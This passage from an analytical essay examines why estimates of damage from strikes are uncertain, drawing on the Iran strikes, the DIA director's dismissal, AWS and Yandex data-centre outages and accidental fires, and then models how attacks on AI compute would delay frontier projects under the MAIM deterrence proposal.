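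Output may not fall even when the machines have certainly been destroyed. After the Second World War, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey studied the effects of Allied bombing on Germany. *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the survey found far more spare capacity in German industry than anyone had realised, because Germany had partly demobilised in 1940 and did not fully mobilise again until late 1944. A factory using only 60% of its machines can lose a third of them and, after some rearranging, produce as much as before.

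Analysts who agree about the damage can still disagree about the delay if they use different baselines. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that American timelines for Iran tend to end with a weapon that Iran could deliver, and Israeli ones with a rudimentary device. In a hypothetical case, producing the bomb material takes six months, building a crude device takes another three, and a missile, developed in parallel, takes 24. A raid that adds a year to producing the material delays the crude device from month 9 to month 21, but doesn't delay the deliverable weapon, because the missile isn't ready until month 24 anyway.

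Governments may also have a motive for choosing a particular baseline. If ministers justified an attack by warning that a bomb was weeks away, they have committed themselves to a very early baseline, which will make any later recovery look like a long delay.

A state's response is usually harder to predict than the damage, but Rosemary Kelanic, of the think tank Defense Priorities, told the Washington Examiner in *Iran deja vu* that Iran's recovery from the 2026 war was predictable because the weapons under attack were cheap to replace. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cites reports that Iran could field up to 70% of its pre-war mobile missile launchers and was regaining access to bombed sites. That percentage includes launchers that the strikes missed as well as any that Iran has since dug out, repaired or built, so it can't be used to tell whether the first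 damage estimates were wrong or Iran recovered quickly.

### Deception by the side under attack

A state under attack controls much of the evidence and usually benefits from hiding what survived. A pilot who destroys a convincing decoy reports a success in good faith, so nobody goes back to strike the real weapon.

A state that fears another raid may also exaggerate its losses. It can leave wreckage where it lies, put off visible repairs and let eavesdroppers hear its officials despair. No proven example has yet emerged from the strikes on Iraq, Yugoslavia, Syria or Iran. This is only weak evidence that states don't exaggerate, because a successful pretence would look like heavy damage. A state can also benefit without pretending, by leaving an attacker's inflated claim uncorrected, as Barzashka suggested Iran did after Stuxnet.

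A government that hides what survived or exaggerates its losses leads the attacker to overestimate the damage. If it plays down its losses to look strong to its own people or in negotiations, the attacker becomes more likely to underestimate the damage. In June 2025 The Washington Post reported intercepted messages in which Iranians described the damage as less devastating than expected. The speakers may have been right, but they may also have been guessing or trying to reassure someone.

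### Who grades the strike?

Armed forces often assess their own attacks. According to The Bulwark, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) places its analysts inside the military commands whose strikes they help assess. The officers who planned a raid would like it to have worked, and so would the companies that made the weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, GAO found that the Pentagon and its contractors made overstated claims about stealth fighters, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs.

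Commands also need accurate assessments to decide whether to attack again. A general who wrongly reports that a missile battery has been destroyed may lose aircraft to it the next day. Commands also don't always rate their own strikes highly. According to a CNN report that the political scientist Daniel Drezner quotes, the DIA's June 2025 estimate of a set-back of a few months rested on a damage assessment by US Central Command, which was responsible for the strikes.

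Some agencies correct for exaggeration by applying a fixed discount. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, Army intelligence officers counted 75% of the equipment that pilots of A-10 attack aircraft claimed to have destroyed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways* describes how CIA officials complained that the claims were wildly off, and by the end of the war officers counted only a third. This change reduced the estimate for 100 claimed tanks from 75 to 33 without any new evidence about individual tanks.

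Even with such discounts, the totals were too high. Central Command estimated that air attacks had destroyed 388 tanks in three Republican Guard divisions before the ground offensive. A congressional study later found from aerial photographs that this was at least 100% too high, and perhaps 134%, so the true number was probably between about 166 and 194. A fixed discount works only if pilots keep exaggerating by the same amount, and they probably don't. For instance, as wrecks accumulate, pilots are more likely to attack one by mistake and claim it again.

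Political leaders gain from a high estimate when they want to show success, and from a low one when they want to strike again or demand concessions. After the June 2025 raids, President Trump said that they had set Iran's programme back "basically decades", far longer than the American agencies estimated. By March 2026 his administration was insisting that any peace deal should remove Iran's enriched uranium, which The Washington Times interpreted as a tacit admission that important parts of the programme remained.

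Leaks do little to correct the public's understanding, because people choose what to leak. An official whose findings match the president's statement has little reason to call a reporter, so the public hears mainly the official claim and whatever contradicts it most sharply. Reports of leaked figures also tend to omit their caveats. The DIA had marked its hurried report low-confidence and, according to Just Security, had not coordinated it with other agencies. Officials who disputed the report were also selective, citing new information from "historically reliable sources" without saying how close those sources were to the evidence or whether anyone had corroborated them.

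### Why the disputes keep returning

Joshua Rovner, who wrote American University's essay on the Iran strikes, traces these quarrels to the persuasive power of secret information. Political leaders fear that intelligence officials will use secrets to undermine their plans, while the officials fear that leaders will bully them into giving convenient answers. He points to similar breakdowns over enemy strength in Vietnam and Soviet missiles in the early years of détente.

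Rovner thinks the suspicion has grown since the Cold War because governments now publish so much intelligence. The public expects to see the findings, so both sides have more reason to fight over them. He warned in 2025 that the argument about the underground plant at Fordow might lead the White House to press intelligence chiefs to support its position, especially if critics demanded a public accounting.

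His argument better explains why the disputes become bitter than why the estimates differ. The rival tank counts of 1991 differed largely because they were based on different evidence and counting rules, and they would have differed even if everyone had trusted one another. His argument also doesn't show which side is right, since an agency that resists political pressure can still be wrong about the damage.

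### The dismissal of the DIA's director

In August 2025, two months after the DIA's report leaked, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The government has never confirmed a link between the two events, though many people connected them. Strobel, Robertson and Lamothe reported in *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency, Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse* that the only reason their sources immediately gave was "loss of confidence". According to the military news site Task & Purpose, the armed forces use that phrase for anything from poor performance to personal misconduct.

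CBS News' *Three-star general Jeffrey Kruse ousted as Defense Intelligence Agency director* reported that the government told the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees about the dismissal but gave them no reason for it. The Pentagon's spokesman said only that senior officers serve at the pleasure of the president and the defence secretary. DefenseScoop's *‘Rainman’ takes charge of DIA* (2026) still described the dismissal as unexplained when Kruse's successor took over six months later.

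The link between General Kruse's firing and the DIA's report on the Iran strikes is therefore an inference. Senator Mark Warner drew it from the timing, in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on the Firing of Gen. Jeffrey Kruse* (2025). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without an explanation one could only assume a political motive. Trump had repeatedly attacked the report, and earlier that month he had fired the official in charge of employment statistics after a poor jobs report, according to Marshall Independent's *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of damage from Iran strikes* (2025).

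Kruse may, however, have lost his post in a wider purge that would have included him even without the Iran report. Hegseth also dismissed the heads of the Navy Reserve and of Naval Special Warfare Command at the same time, and neither ran an agency that had assessed the raids. A few months earlier, the administration had removed the director of the National Security Agency without a public explanation. The Iran report is a plausible cause of Kruse's dismissal, perhaps one of several, but nobody has established that it was.

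Whatever the real reason for the dismissal, analysts who believe their director was fired over an unwelcome finding may soften the next one. One DIA employee told CBS News that colleagues were already openly worried about the politicisation of their work. There is no public sign so far that this changed the estimates for Iran. In spring 2026, well after Kruse's dismissal, American intelligence agencies still put Iran nine months to a year from a bomb.

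### When estimates are too low

Some estimates understate a strike's effect because analysts count only the damage they can confirm, which is very little on the first day. The DIA's early view that Iran's centrifuges had largely survived now looks doubtful for this reason. About a week after the raids, Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) cautioned that it was too early for firm conclusions in either direction.

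Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* argues that intelligence agencies badly underrated American air power in both 1991 and 2025. It says Iraq turned out to have lost 3,700 of its 4,280 tanks (86%), and that the DIA's analysts repeated the mistake in 2025 by neglecting the effects of blast and pressure underground. The point about blast is reasonable, but the tank figure is much weaker evidence. It appears to include losses from the ground offensive, so it can't show how many tanks air strikes had destroyed beforehand, and the congressional study found that Central Command had overcounted destroyed tanks.

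A programme can also be delayed for longer than the repairs take. If a laboratory takes one year to rebuild but replacements for the scientists who were killed need two years to learn the work, the programme loses two years, provided that it needs both the laboratory and the expertise and can't find the expertise elsewhere. An analyst relying on photographs of the building site would estimate one year. It is unclear how often this happens.

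Fear of another attack can cause further delay. The IAEA has reported no attempt to repair the plants that Iran lost in June 2025. If fear is the reason, an estimate based on repair time alone would omit the time Iran waits before starting repairs. But leaders can end this kind of delay whenever they choose, and restoring the plants may not affect how soon Iran could build a bomb.

Claims about how much of a programme or an army a strike destroyed have more often been too high than too low. But the famous cases may exaggerate this tendency, because a confident claim of victory is more likely to prompt an inquiry than a cautious estimate that turns out too low. Too few outcomes are known to say how often estimates of a programme's delay are too long or too short.

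### What time, sensors and access can fix

More time helps most when the first report was hurried. Analysts can wait for clear weather, combine sources and let other agencies challenge their conclusions. Over several months, they can also watch what the state does instead of guessing. But the state can use that time to clear wreckage and move equipment.

Better sensors improve measurements of craters, heat and traffic, mostly at sites analysts already watch. Wider searches might find some hidden plants and reduce the error from incomplete target lists, but a few centrifuge cascades in an ordinary building could still escape notice. Sharper pictures and more time can't remove the incentives to misreport. Intelligence agencies have safeguards against this, such as peer review and standard confidence levels, which O'Neill thinks work best when politicians don't interfere with the analysts.

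Finding out whether machines in a collapsed hall can still run usually requires access, so that inspectors can count and test them. But visiting the bombed sites won't reveal an undeclared plant. To find one, inspectors need to search elsewhere, question staff and read the programme's records, and in Iraq even this took years. The records and interviews are also the best evidence for the baseline.

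## How long do damaged data centres stay out of service, and did anyone predict it?

The owner of a bombed data centre has most of what analysts of a hidden weapons programme lack. It can send engineers into the building, and it knows what equipment was there and what it plans to do next. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage over the internet. Despite these advantages, AWS's forecasts of the recovery time grew from hours to months within two months.

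### AWS's forecasts

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three clusters called availability zones. The zones are built some distance apart so that one accident won't disable them all. When one data centre fails, others in its zone normally take over, but losing several at once can leave too little capacity for all the work (Fortune, 2026). *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain.

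On 1 March AWS said that "objects" had struck a data centre in one UAE zone and started a fire. It expected to restore the zone's connection in "several hours". A day later it expected recovery to take "at least a day", because it had to repair the building and its cooling and power systems (404 Media quotes both statements). On 3 March, Gulf time, it acknowledged that drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE and landed close to one in Bahrain. It now expected recovery to be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

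AWS then stopped giving public timelines and said it would contact affected customers directly, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. In early April Big Technology, a newsletter, published an internal message saying the company had no timeline for either region. On 30 April AWS said restoring the UAE region would take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that AWS had suspended billing there and that its status page still listed 37 disrupted services.

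On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore the data and resources held only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* reports that work continued on the other two UAE zones. AWS promised another update on the UAE "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no date for reopening either. In late October EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still treated the September announcement as the most recent update.

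Of these forecasts, only "several hours" was clearly wrong. AWS made it about the UAE zone whose data it gave up on 198 days later. AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on at the time, so its engineers had probably not inspected the damage properly. "At least a day" was true but, like the Pentagon's "one to two years at least" for Iran, it had no upper limit.

"Prolonged" was also right, and it came early enough to help customers decide whether to leave, but it was too vague to check against the outage's actual length. "Several months" is harder to judge. Parts of the UAE region were still out of service nearly six months later, so anyone who had planned for three or four months would have planned for too short an outage. AWS had predicted a long outage by the third day, but it never publicly gave a specific length.

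### Why the outage is a poor measure of the damage

Later events caused part of the outage. Disruption to a second Bahrain zone in April took the entire region offline, and Big Technology reported several hits on Amazon's facilities in both countries. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* adds that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site, which Iranian state media claimed had been "destroyed". It isn't fair to judge a forecast made in early March against the total outage, because some of the damage happened after that.

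Water added to the damage from the impacts. AWS said that firefighting had soaked some of its infrastructure. Any estimate of the strikes' effect should include this water damage, but an outsider looking at a photograph of a damaged roof could easily miss it.

An owner that could start repairs still has a reason to wait while the danger continues. The fighting was less intense after April, but EnterpriseAM describes intermittent missile and drone strikes over the following months and renewed Iranian threats against technology companies in October. New servers in the same building might soon be hit too. Supply problems may have added to the delay, since worldwide demand for equipment and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz have held up other data centre projects in the Gulf.

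Amazon could also afford to leave the sites closed. It planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the delay. But Amazon could not use equipment it sent to Bahrain somewhere safer. It said it was already replacing infrastructure in the UAE but promised only another update for Bahrain, and AWS has not explained the difference.

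The time a site spends out of service is therefore an upper limit on how long the repairs had to take. AWS might have reopened the Bahrain region within a few months if it had urgently needed the region and nobody had attacked it again. The same problem affects the evidence on Iran's enrichment plants.

### The site, the data and the customers

The sites stayed down for months, but many of the companies that used them recovered sooner. EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the food-delivery company Talabat and several financial services were working again within days of the first strikes. The news outlet, which had also used AWS, restored its website by moving it to another region and recovering missing data by hand from local copies. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down at that point.

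Christian points out that many banks, hospitals and government agencies have to keep their data inside the country. Those with no other site there had to put up with the outage, and how long it lasted could depend on repairs to the damaged sites. For a food-delivery company, it depended mainly on how quickly its engineers could set up elsewhere.

The interval between strikes probably also reduced the number of customers who lost data. AWS began advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first zone failed in March, and most had moved by the time the second failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone system was designed to withstand.

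An estimate of months out of service does not measure data loss well. A customer who kept the only copy of its records in Bahrain will not get them back when the region reopens, while a customer with a copy in Europe lost little or nothing.

### Yandex's faster recovery

Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres run by Yandex, the Russian search and cloud company. Two shut down completely and the third lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Yandex said it couldn't yet give a date for restoring the damaged infrastructure. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites a newspaper's industry source who thought deliveries of replacement equipment could take up to six months. Others in the market thought it would be nearly impossible to get many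 servers before the end of the year.

On 30 October, 19 days after the last of these attacks, Yandex said that the main functions of all its services were working again (*После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026)). It had found other places to run them. The Russian government helped it find reserve sites, and three rival companies agreed to help move its customers. Yandex also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which it said usually takes months (Vedomosti, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026)).

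The six-month forecast was about deliveries of equipment and can't be fully checked until April 2027, so none of this disproves it. But it would have been badly wrong as a forecast of when Yandex's users would get their services back. Most of this account comes from Yandex, which had good reason to show customers a quick recovery. "All services" left out some features, and Vedomosti reports that the company restored payments before transaction histories, so the date of recovery depends on which function a user needed.

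Yandex's 19-day recovery is not directly comparable with Amazon's outage of nearly eight months, because Yandex's December account covered services and data and did not say when the damaged buildings would reopen. Many of Amazon's Gulf customers resumed work within days by using other sites. Yandex did have more reason to hurry, because it had lost half its data centres and much of Russia's internet depended on them, whereas Amazon could send its Gulf customers to Europe, Asia or the United States.

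Yandex lost some data too. It recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and said the other 2.84% was gone for good, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. Its public file-storage service did better because Yandex kept copies of each file at different sites. By the end of November, the company had not confirmed that any files there were permanently lost, although restoring access had taken several weeks.

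### Forecasts after accidental fires

Accidents are a simpler test of recovery forecasts than strikes, because the owner usually wants the site back in service as soon as possible and nobody is likely to attack it during the repairs.

The best forecast followed a fire on 19 March 2021 at a plant in Naka, Japan, where Renesas makes chips for cars. Two days later the company said it aimed to restart production within a month, and it did so on 17 April, despite finding about twice as many damaged machines as it first counted. Restarting meant getting the first chips moving through the line again. Renesas then expected to reach full capacity by the end of May, but didn't get there until late June. Restarting production and reaching full capacity differ in much the same way as running a few centrifuge cascades and replacing all of them.

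On 10 March 2021, a fire at the Strasbourg site of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, destroyed one data centre and part of the building next to it. The company soon announced that it would restart the partly burned building on 15 March, but it missed that date. After batteries there began to smoke on 19 March, it decided never to reopen the building. Two other buildings on the site escaped the fire but had no power, so their customers lost service too. Some customers lost their data permanently because their backups were in the same place.

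On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed 96 computer systems, and officials shut down hundreds more. The government expected to have the 96 running again at another centre in about four weeks. It changed its plans several times and restored the last systems only at the end of December, about three months after the fire. It could not recover 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no outside backup.

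The table compares the forecasts with what happened.

| Site | Forecast | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE, 1 March 2026 | "Several hours" | Connection to one zone | Wrong; AWS later gave up on restoring the zone's data |
| AWS, UAE, 2 March 2026 | "At least a day" | Recovery | True, but had no upper limit |
| AWS, UAE and Bahrain, 3 March 2026 | "Prolonged" | Both regions | Right, but gave no length |
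| AWS, UAE, 30 April 2026 | Several months | The UAE region | Still incomplete after nearly six months |
| Yandex, October 2026 | Up to six months, from an industry source | Deliveries of new equipment | Too early to check; main services returned in 19 days |
| Naka, March 2021 | Within a month | First production | Right |
| Naka, April 2021 | End of May | Full capacity | Late June |
| Strasbourg, March 2021 | 15 March | Restarting one damaged building | Never reopened |
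| Daejeon, September 2025 | About four weeks | The 96 destroyed systems | About three months |

All the recovery forecasts that clearly failed were too optimistic, whereas attackers' claims have more often overstated the damage. An owner may promise a quick recovery to keep its customers, or may not have found all the damage yet. But these are only a few well-known cases, and the outcomes range from a delay of a few weeks to a building that never reopened, so they don't give a reliable factor for correcting the next forecast.

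Renesas's success suggests that site access helps most when the forecast covers a narrow milestone and the owner controls the work. AWS also had access, at least after the fires were out, but it could not control the war.

### Ordinary cloud sites and AI training sites

The services that failed in the Gulf were mostly ordinary ones, such as storage, databases and rented servers. Such a site serves many customers, and most need only a small share of its machines. These customers can move to wherever there is spare capacity, which is why so many were working again within days.

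A large AI training run is much harder to spread across other sites, because its chips have to work together. To continue elsewhere at the same speed, the developer needs another cluster of about the same size, with enough power and cooling, and there may not be one available. Justin Copie, who heads a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce AI computing capacity already is.

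In other ways a training run is easier to move than a bank's computer systems. It has no nearby users who need instant replies, so the new site can be on another continent. Developers also regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model weights and other data needed to resume the run. If a fire destroys the building 60 days into a run, the developer loses an hour's work if the latest copy stored elsewhere is an hour old, and all 60 days if every copy was in the building. In either case it also has to wait for other chips, which could take hours or months.

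Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses partly to train AI models, were in two of the damaged data centres. In late October the company said that all three were unharmed and that it was setting them up at new sites, but it did not say when they would restart (CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026)). If that is true, the machines survived but were out of use for at least two weeks.

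Yandex's example may not apply to the largest AI developers. The company's supercomputers date from about 2021, and by June 2026 the most powerful ranked only 101st in the world. They also work independently of one another, so each can go wherever there is room. A developer that needs all its chips to work together can't split them up so easily.

The two kinds of site also overlap in what they do. A Yandex executive quoted by CNews said that the company automatically switches some of its servers to training at night, when fewer people use its services. Losing ordinary servers could therefore slow training even if every supercomputer survived, because the remaining servers would have less idle time. A company could instead prioritise training and let its users wait.

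## How far would strikes on compute set back a frontier AI project?

A country with many data centres could lose several for months, as Amazon did in the Gulf, and still finish its most advanced AI model on time. The delay depends on how much of the country's compute an attack destroys, how fast new chips arrive afterwards and who gets to use the compute that is left. Nobody is known to have destroyed a large share of any country's AI chips, so every estimate of this delay comes from a model or expert judgement and is untested against a real case.

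### Why MAIM depends on the length of the delay

In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence, or AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. A threatened state could respond with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the rival's data centres. If each power expects the others to do this, none gains much by racing ahead.

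Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the challenger. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. The second is that China will therefore attack American AI development, and the third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70% and each of the others about 60% if the earlier ones hold, so the chance that all three are true is about 25%.

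The second claim counts as true only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. Delaney's 60% therefore combines the chance that China attacks with the chance that the attacks cause that much delay, and there is no way to separate the two. Someone who was certain of an attack but thought it would delay the United States by only three months would have to give the second claim a probability of zero.

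A state can deter a rival by denial, convincing it that its project will fail, or by punishment, convincing it that the consequences will be too severe. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, points out that MAIM's threats range from disrupting AI projects to attacking other assets, so they include both kinds. For denial to work, an attack must cause a long delay. If it delays the leader by five months, a challenger that was a year behind is still seven months behind, and it may now be at war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress but not stop it permanently, because some advances do not need large clusters of chips in particular places.

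### A simple model

Suppose a country's total compute triples every year and an attack destroys 90% of it in one day. Call the yearly growth factor *g* (here 3) and the share destroyed *f* (here 0.9).

If new chips keep arriving on the old schedule, the country gets back to its old total when the new deliveries equal the loss:

time to regain the old total = ln(1 + f) ÷ ln(g) = ln(1.9) ÷ ln(3) = 0.58 years, or about 7 months

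Here ln is the natural logarithm. Without the attack, the country would have had 1.9 times its old total after seven months. Subtracting the loss of 0.9 times the old total leaves it with the amount it had before the attack.

If growth restarts from the chips that survived, the country has to multiply a tenth of its old total by ten:

time to regain the old total = ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln(g) = ln(10) ÷ ln(3) = 2.1 years, or about 25 months

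Both times are shorter for effective compute if algorithms also become three times as efficient each year.

| After the attack | Old compute returns in | Old *effective* compute returns in |
|---|---|---|
| New chips arrive on the old schedule | 7 months | 5 months |
| Growth restarts from what survived | 25 months | 13 months |

The damage is the same in both rows, but in the second, deliveries of new chips also fall by 90%. This could happen if the owners were paying for new chips with income from the old ones. An attacker that kept destroying 90% of new chips would have the same effect. Analysts who agreed exactly on what an attack destroyed could therefore still disagree by a year and a half about when the compute would return.

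The gap between the two estimates grows for more distant goals. If a project needs ten times as much compute as the country had before the attack, and chips keep arriving on schedule, the attack delays it by only about four weeks because the later deliveries are much larger than the loss. If growth instead restarts from the compute that survived, the delay is still 25 months.

Tripling is only an illustrative rate. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, put growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5 times a year in November 2026. If a country's total grew at that rate, the two recovery times for hardware would be about 8 and 30 months. In 2023, growth was roughly six times a year. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations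 of chips. These figures are worldwide, and a single country's compute may grow faster or more slowly.

### Work that survives the attack

The simple model measures how fast a country can compute, not what its AI can do. If a copy of the AI's weights survives the attack, the developer works more slowly but keeps the AI it has already trained.

Suppose a model's capability depends on all the effective compute that the developer has spent on it. Better hardware and better algorithms each triple the developer's rate of effective compute every year, and an attack cuts that rate by 90%, after which growth resumes from the lower level. A project that still had to double its accumulated total would have finished in just under 4 months without the attack, but now takes about 13 months, a set-back of about 9 months. A project that needed only another 10% would have finished in about two weeks, and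 the attack delays it by a little over three months. For distant goals, the set-back approaches the 13 months in the table.

An attack near the end of a project therefore causes less delay than an earlier one that destroys the same share of the chips. But the calculation treats training as one continuous effort. Developers sometimes change a model's design and have to train it again from the beginning, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips.

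### A 2026 model of attacks on compute

A more detailed model, published in 2026, estimates how long attacks on compute would delay the United States and China in reaching given levels of effective compute, such as the amount thought necessary to train a superintelligence. For each country, it forecasts when the leading developer would reach that level with and without an attack, and takes the difference as the set-back.

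The model's hardware forecast starts from a projection of the world's AI chips and each country's share of them. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack. This assumes that the United States will have cut off some of China's imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. The software forecast draws on the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Progress in algorithms depends partly on having compute for experiments, so an attack on hardware also slows software progress.

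The model has three levels of attack.

| Level | What the attacker does | Effect on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, existing chips | Destroys 50 to 90% of a country's compute once | Short, because new chips soon replace the loss |
| Minimal, chip supply | Stops most production of new chips | Nearly ten times as long at its peak, but shrinks as the goal gets closer |
| Medium | Does both | Similar peak, but lasts longer |
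| Maximal | Does both, then destroys 90% of new compute every month | Longest |

The first result agrees with the top row of the simple model, in which chips keep arriving on schedule. The model also helps explain why the other results depend on timing. If chip deliveries stop for two years, any goal that needs more chips than the country already has is delayed by about two years. If the country already has enough, stopping deliveries causes no delay. But if the attacker also destroys 90% of the existing chips, the country has to wait two years for deliveries to resume and another seven months to regain its old total.

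In the model, attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years overall, and by no more than three years if they come in the last year before it would have arrived. In a separate calculation, the researcher modelled a 90% cut to the leading developer's present and future compute, combined with an attack on the chip supply. The delay was about seven and a half years for an early attack and six months for one just before the developer would have finished.

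The range of one to five years comes from varying the scenario and has no probability attached. The figure of seven and a half years lies well outside it. The range is best read as a rough guide to what happens under the model's assumptions.

### Giving the surviving chips to one project

Before an attack, a country's leading AI developer has only part of the country's compute and uses some of that to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take chips from other companies and give them to the leading developer. The 2026 model assumes that one developer gets 90% of the surviving compute and of any compute built later, and uses all of it for research and training.

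An invented example shows how much reallocating the surviving compute could shorten the set-back. Suppose the leading developer has 20% of the country's compute and spends 60% of its share on research and training, which is 12% of the national total. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's compute. If the government gives the developer nine-tenths of what is left, and the developer uses all of it for research and training, it has 9% of the old national total for that work, a quarter less than before. If growth resumes from the lower level, the set-back in compute is about 3 months, compared with 25 if the developer's research compute had also fallen by 90%.

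In the 2026 model, this response almost cancels the medium attack. When the attacker only interrupts the supply of chips, the leading project can even end up further along than it would have been without the attack. In the example, the developer's research compute would jump from 12% of the national total to 90%. Without the attack and the government's response, it would have taken about 22 months to grow that much. For any goal the developer could reach in that time, the attack would speed the project up (a negative set-back), as some historians think happened when Iraq responded to the Osirak raid.

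The result depends on the baseline, though. In the 2026 model, the defender concentrates its compute in response to the attack, but a government that believed it was in a race to superintelligence might have done so anyway. The leading developer would then already have had most of the chips, and would have lost nearly the full 90% in the attack.

In the model, the government also hands over the chips in the same month as the attack, which seems very quick. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government would therefore have fairly few owners to deal with, but those companies rent much of their compute to others. The surviving chips would also be of different types and in many places, so they could be used for thousands of separate experiments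 long before they could be used together for one large training run.

### Software progress after an attack

Rapid progress on algorithms helps make up for lost hardware, but only if it continues when researchers have fewer chips. Forecasters informally estimate that a fivefold cut in compute would roughly halve the speed of human researchers' progress on algorithms. If AI systems were doing the research, progress might slow by a factor of about three and a half, because those systems need chips too. In the simple model, halving the speed of algorithmic progress lengthens the recovery of effective compute from 13 months to about 17.

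The benefit of a new algorithm may also depend on how much compute a project has. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* sets out the hypothesis that the most important advances are "compute-dependent", meaning that they help more when more compute is available. To test it, the researchers applied known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, and measured how much extra compute would have given the same result without them. If the hypothesis is right, a country that has lost most of its chips will gain less from the same ideas, and the delay will be longer than a constant rate of algorithmic improvement would imply. But the test model had about 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), far fewer than today's leading models, so the test is limited evidence about how larger models would respond.

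Another calculation, also based on the AI Futures model, gives a much longer delay than the simple formulas. It compares holding a developer's compute at a tenth of its original level with holding it at the original level. Progress is about six times slower with the reduced compute, with an 80% range of three and a half to eight times. A year's progress would therefore take about six years, a delay of about five years, or two and a half to seven using the range. This figure is useful for a lasting loss of compute, but it would greatly overstate the effect of a single attack if replacements arrived within months.

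Any errors in the underlying forecasts of AI progress carry over into both calculations. When the AI Futures Project updated its model in December 2025, it predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it now expected a smaller boost to research before that point. The revision is about as large as the delays that the 2026 attack model predicts. It would not change every estimated delay by three to five years, because each delay is the difference between two predicted dates, and both could move together. But the delays vary greatly with how close the goal is, and a forecaster who is wrong by several years may mistake an early attack for a late one.

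### Would the money and the chips keep coming?

The 2026 model assumes that the attacked country will pay whatever it takes to keep to its original building plans. The researcher acknowledges that private investors and insurers might be unwilling to finance new data centres that could be bombed, and suggests a government might pay instead. That is plausible in a war over AI, but a government would also have to repair other damage and pay for the war.

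Investors' behaviour is another reason for doubt. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, they prefer to expand in steps, checking the returns from each before paying for the next, and each step takes longer as projects get bigger. An attack between two steps would give them a strong reason to wait.

Slower growth after a strike can delay a project more than the loss of chips. Suppose a country loses 90% of its chips and its compute then only doubles each year instead of tripling, because investors and suppliers pull back. It regains its old total after 40 months instead of 25. If the goal needs ten times the old total, the set-back is four and a half years, compared with just over two if growth had continued at the old rate. An estimate based only on the number of destroyed chips would leave out the roughly two and a half years caused by slower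 growth.

In an extreme case, compute stops growing even though no chips are destroyed. In one run of the AI Futures model, using a single forecaster's assumptions, stopping growth at the start of 2027 delays the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. The forecasters warn that this result is very sensitive to when growth stops. Still, the nine-year delay is far longer than the simple model's estimate for losing 90% of the chips while deliveries continue.

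The country might also receive new chips faster than assumed. After an attack, manufacturers might send it chips meant for other buyers, and it might regain its old total in less than seven months. This would be easier for a small country than for the United States, which has so much of the world's compute that few buyers elsewhere could give up enough chips to replace what it lost.

The attacker's losses also matter for MAIM. China relies on foreign chips, so the 2026 model's author expects an attack on America's chip supply to damage China's AI development too. If an interruption delays both countries by two years, China gains time before superintelligence arrives but is no closer to catching up.

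### Judgements made without a model

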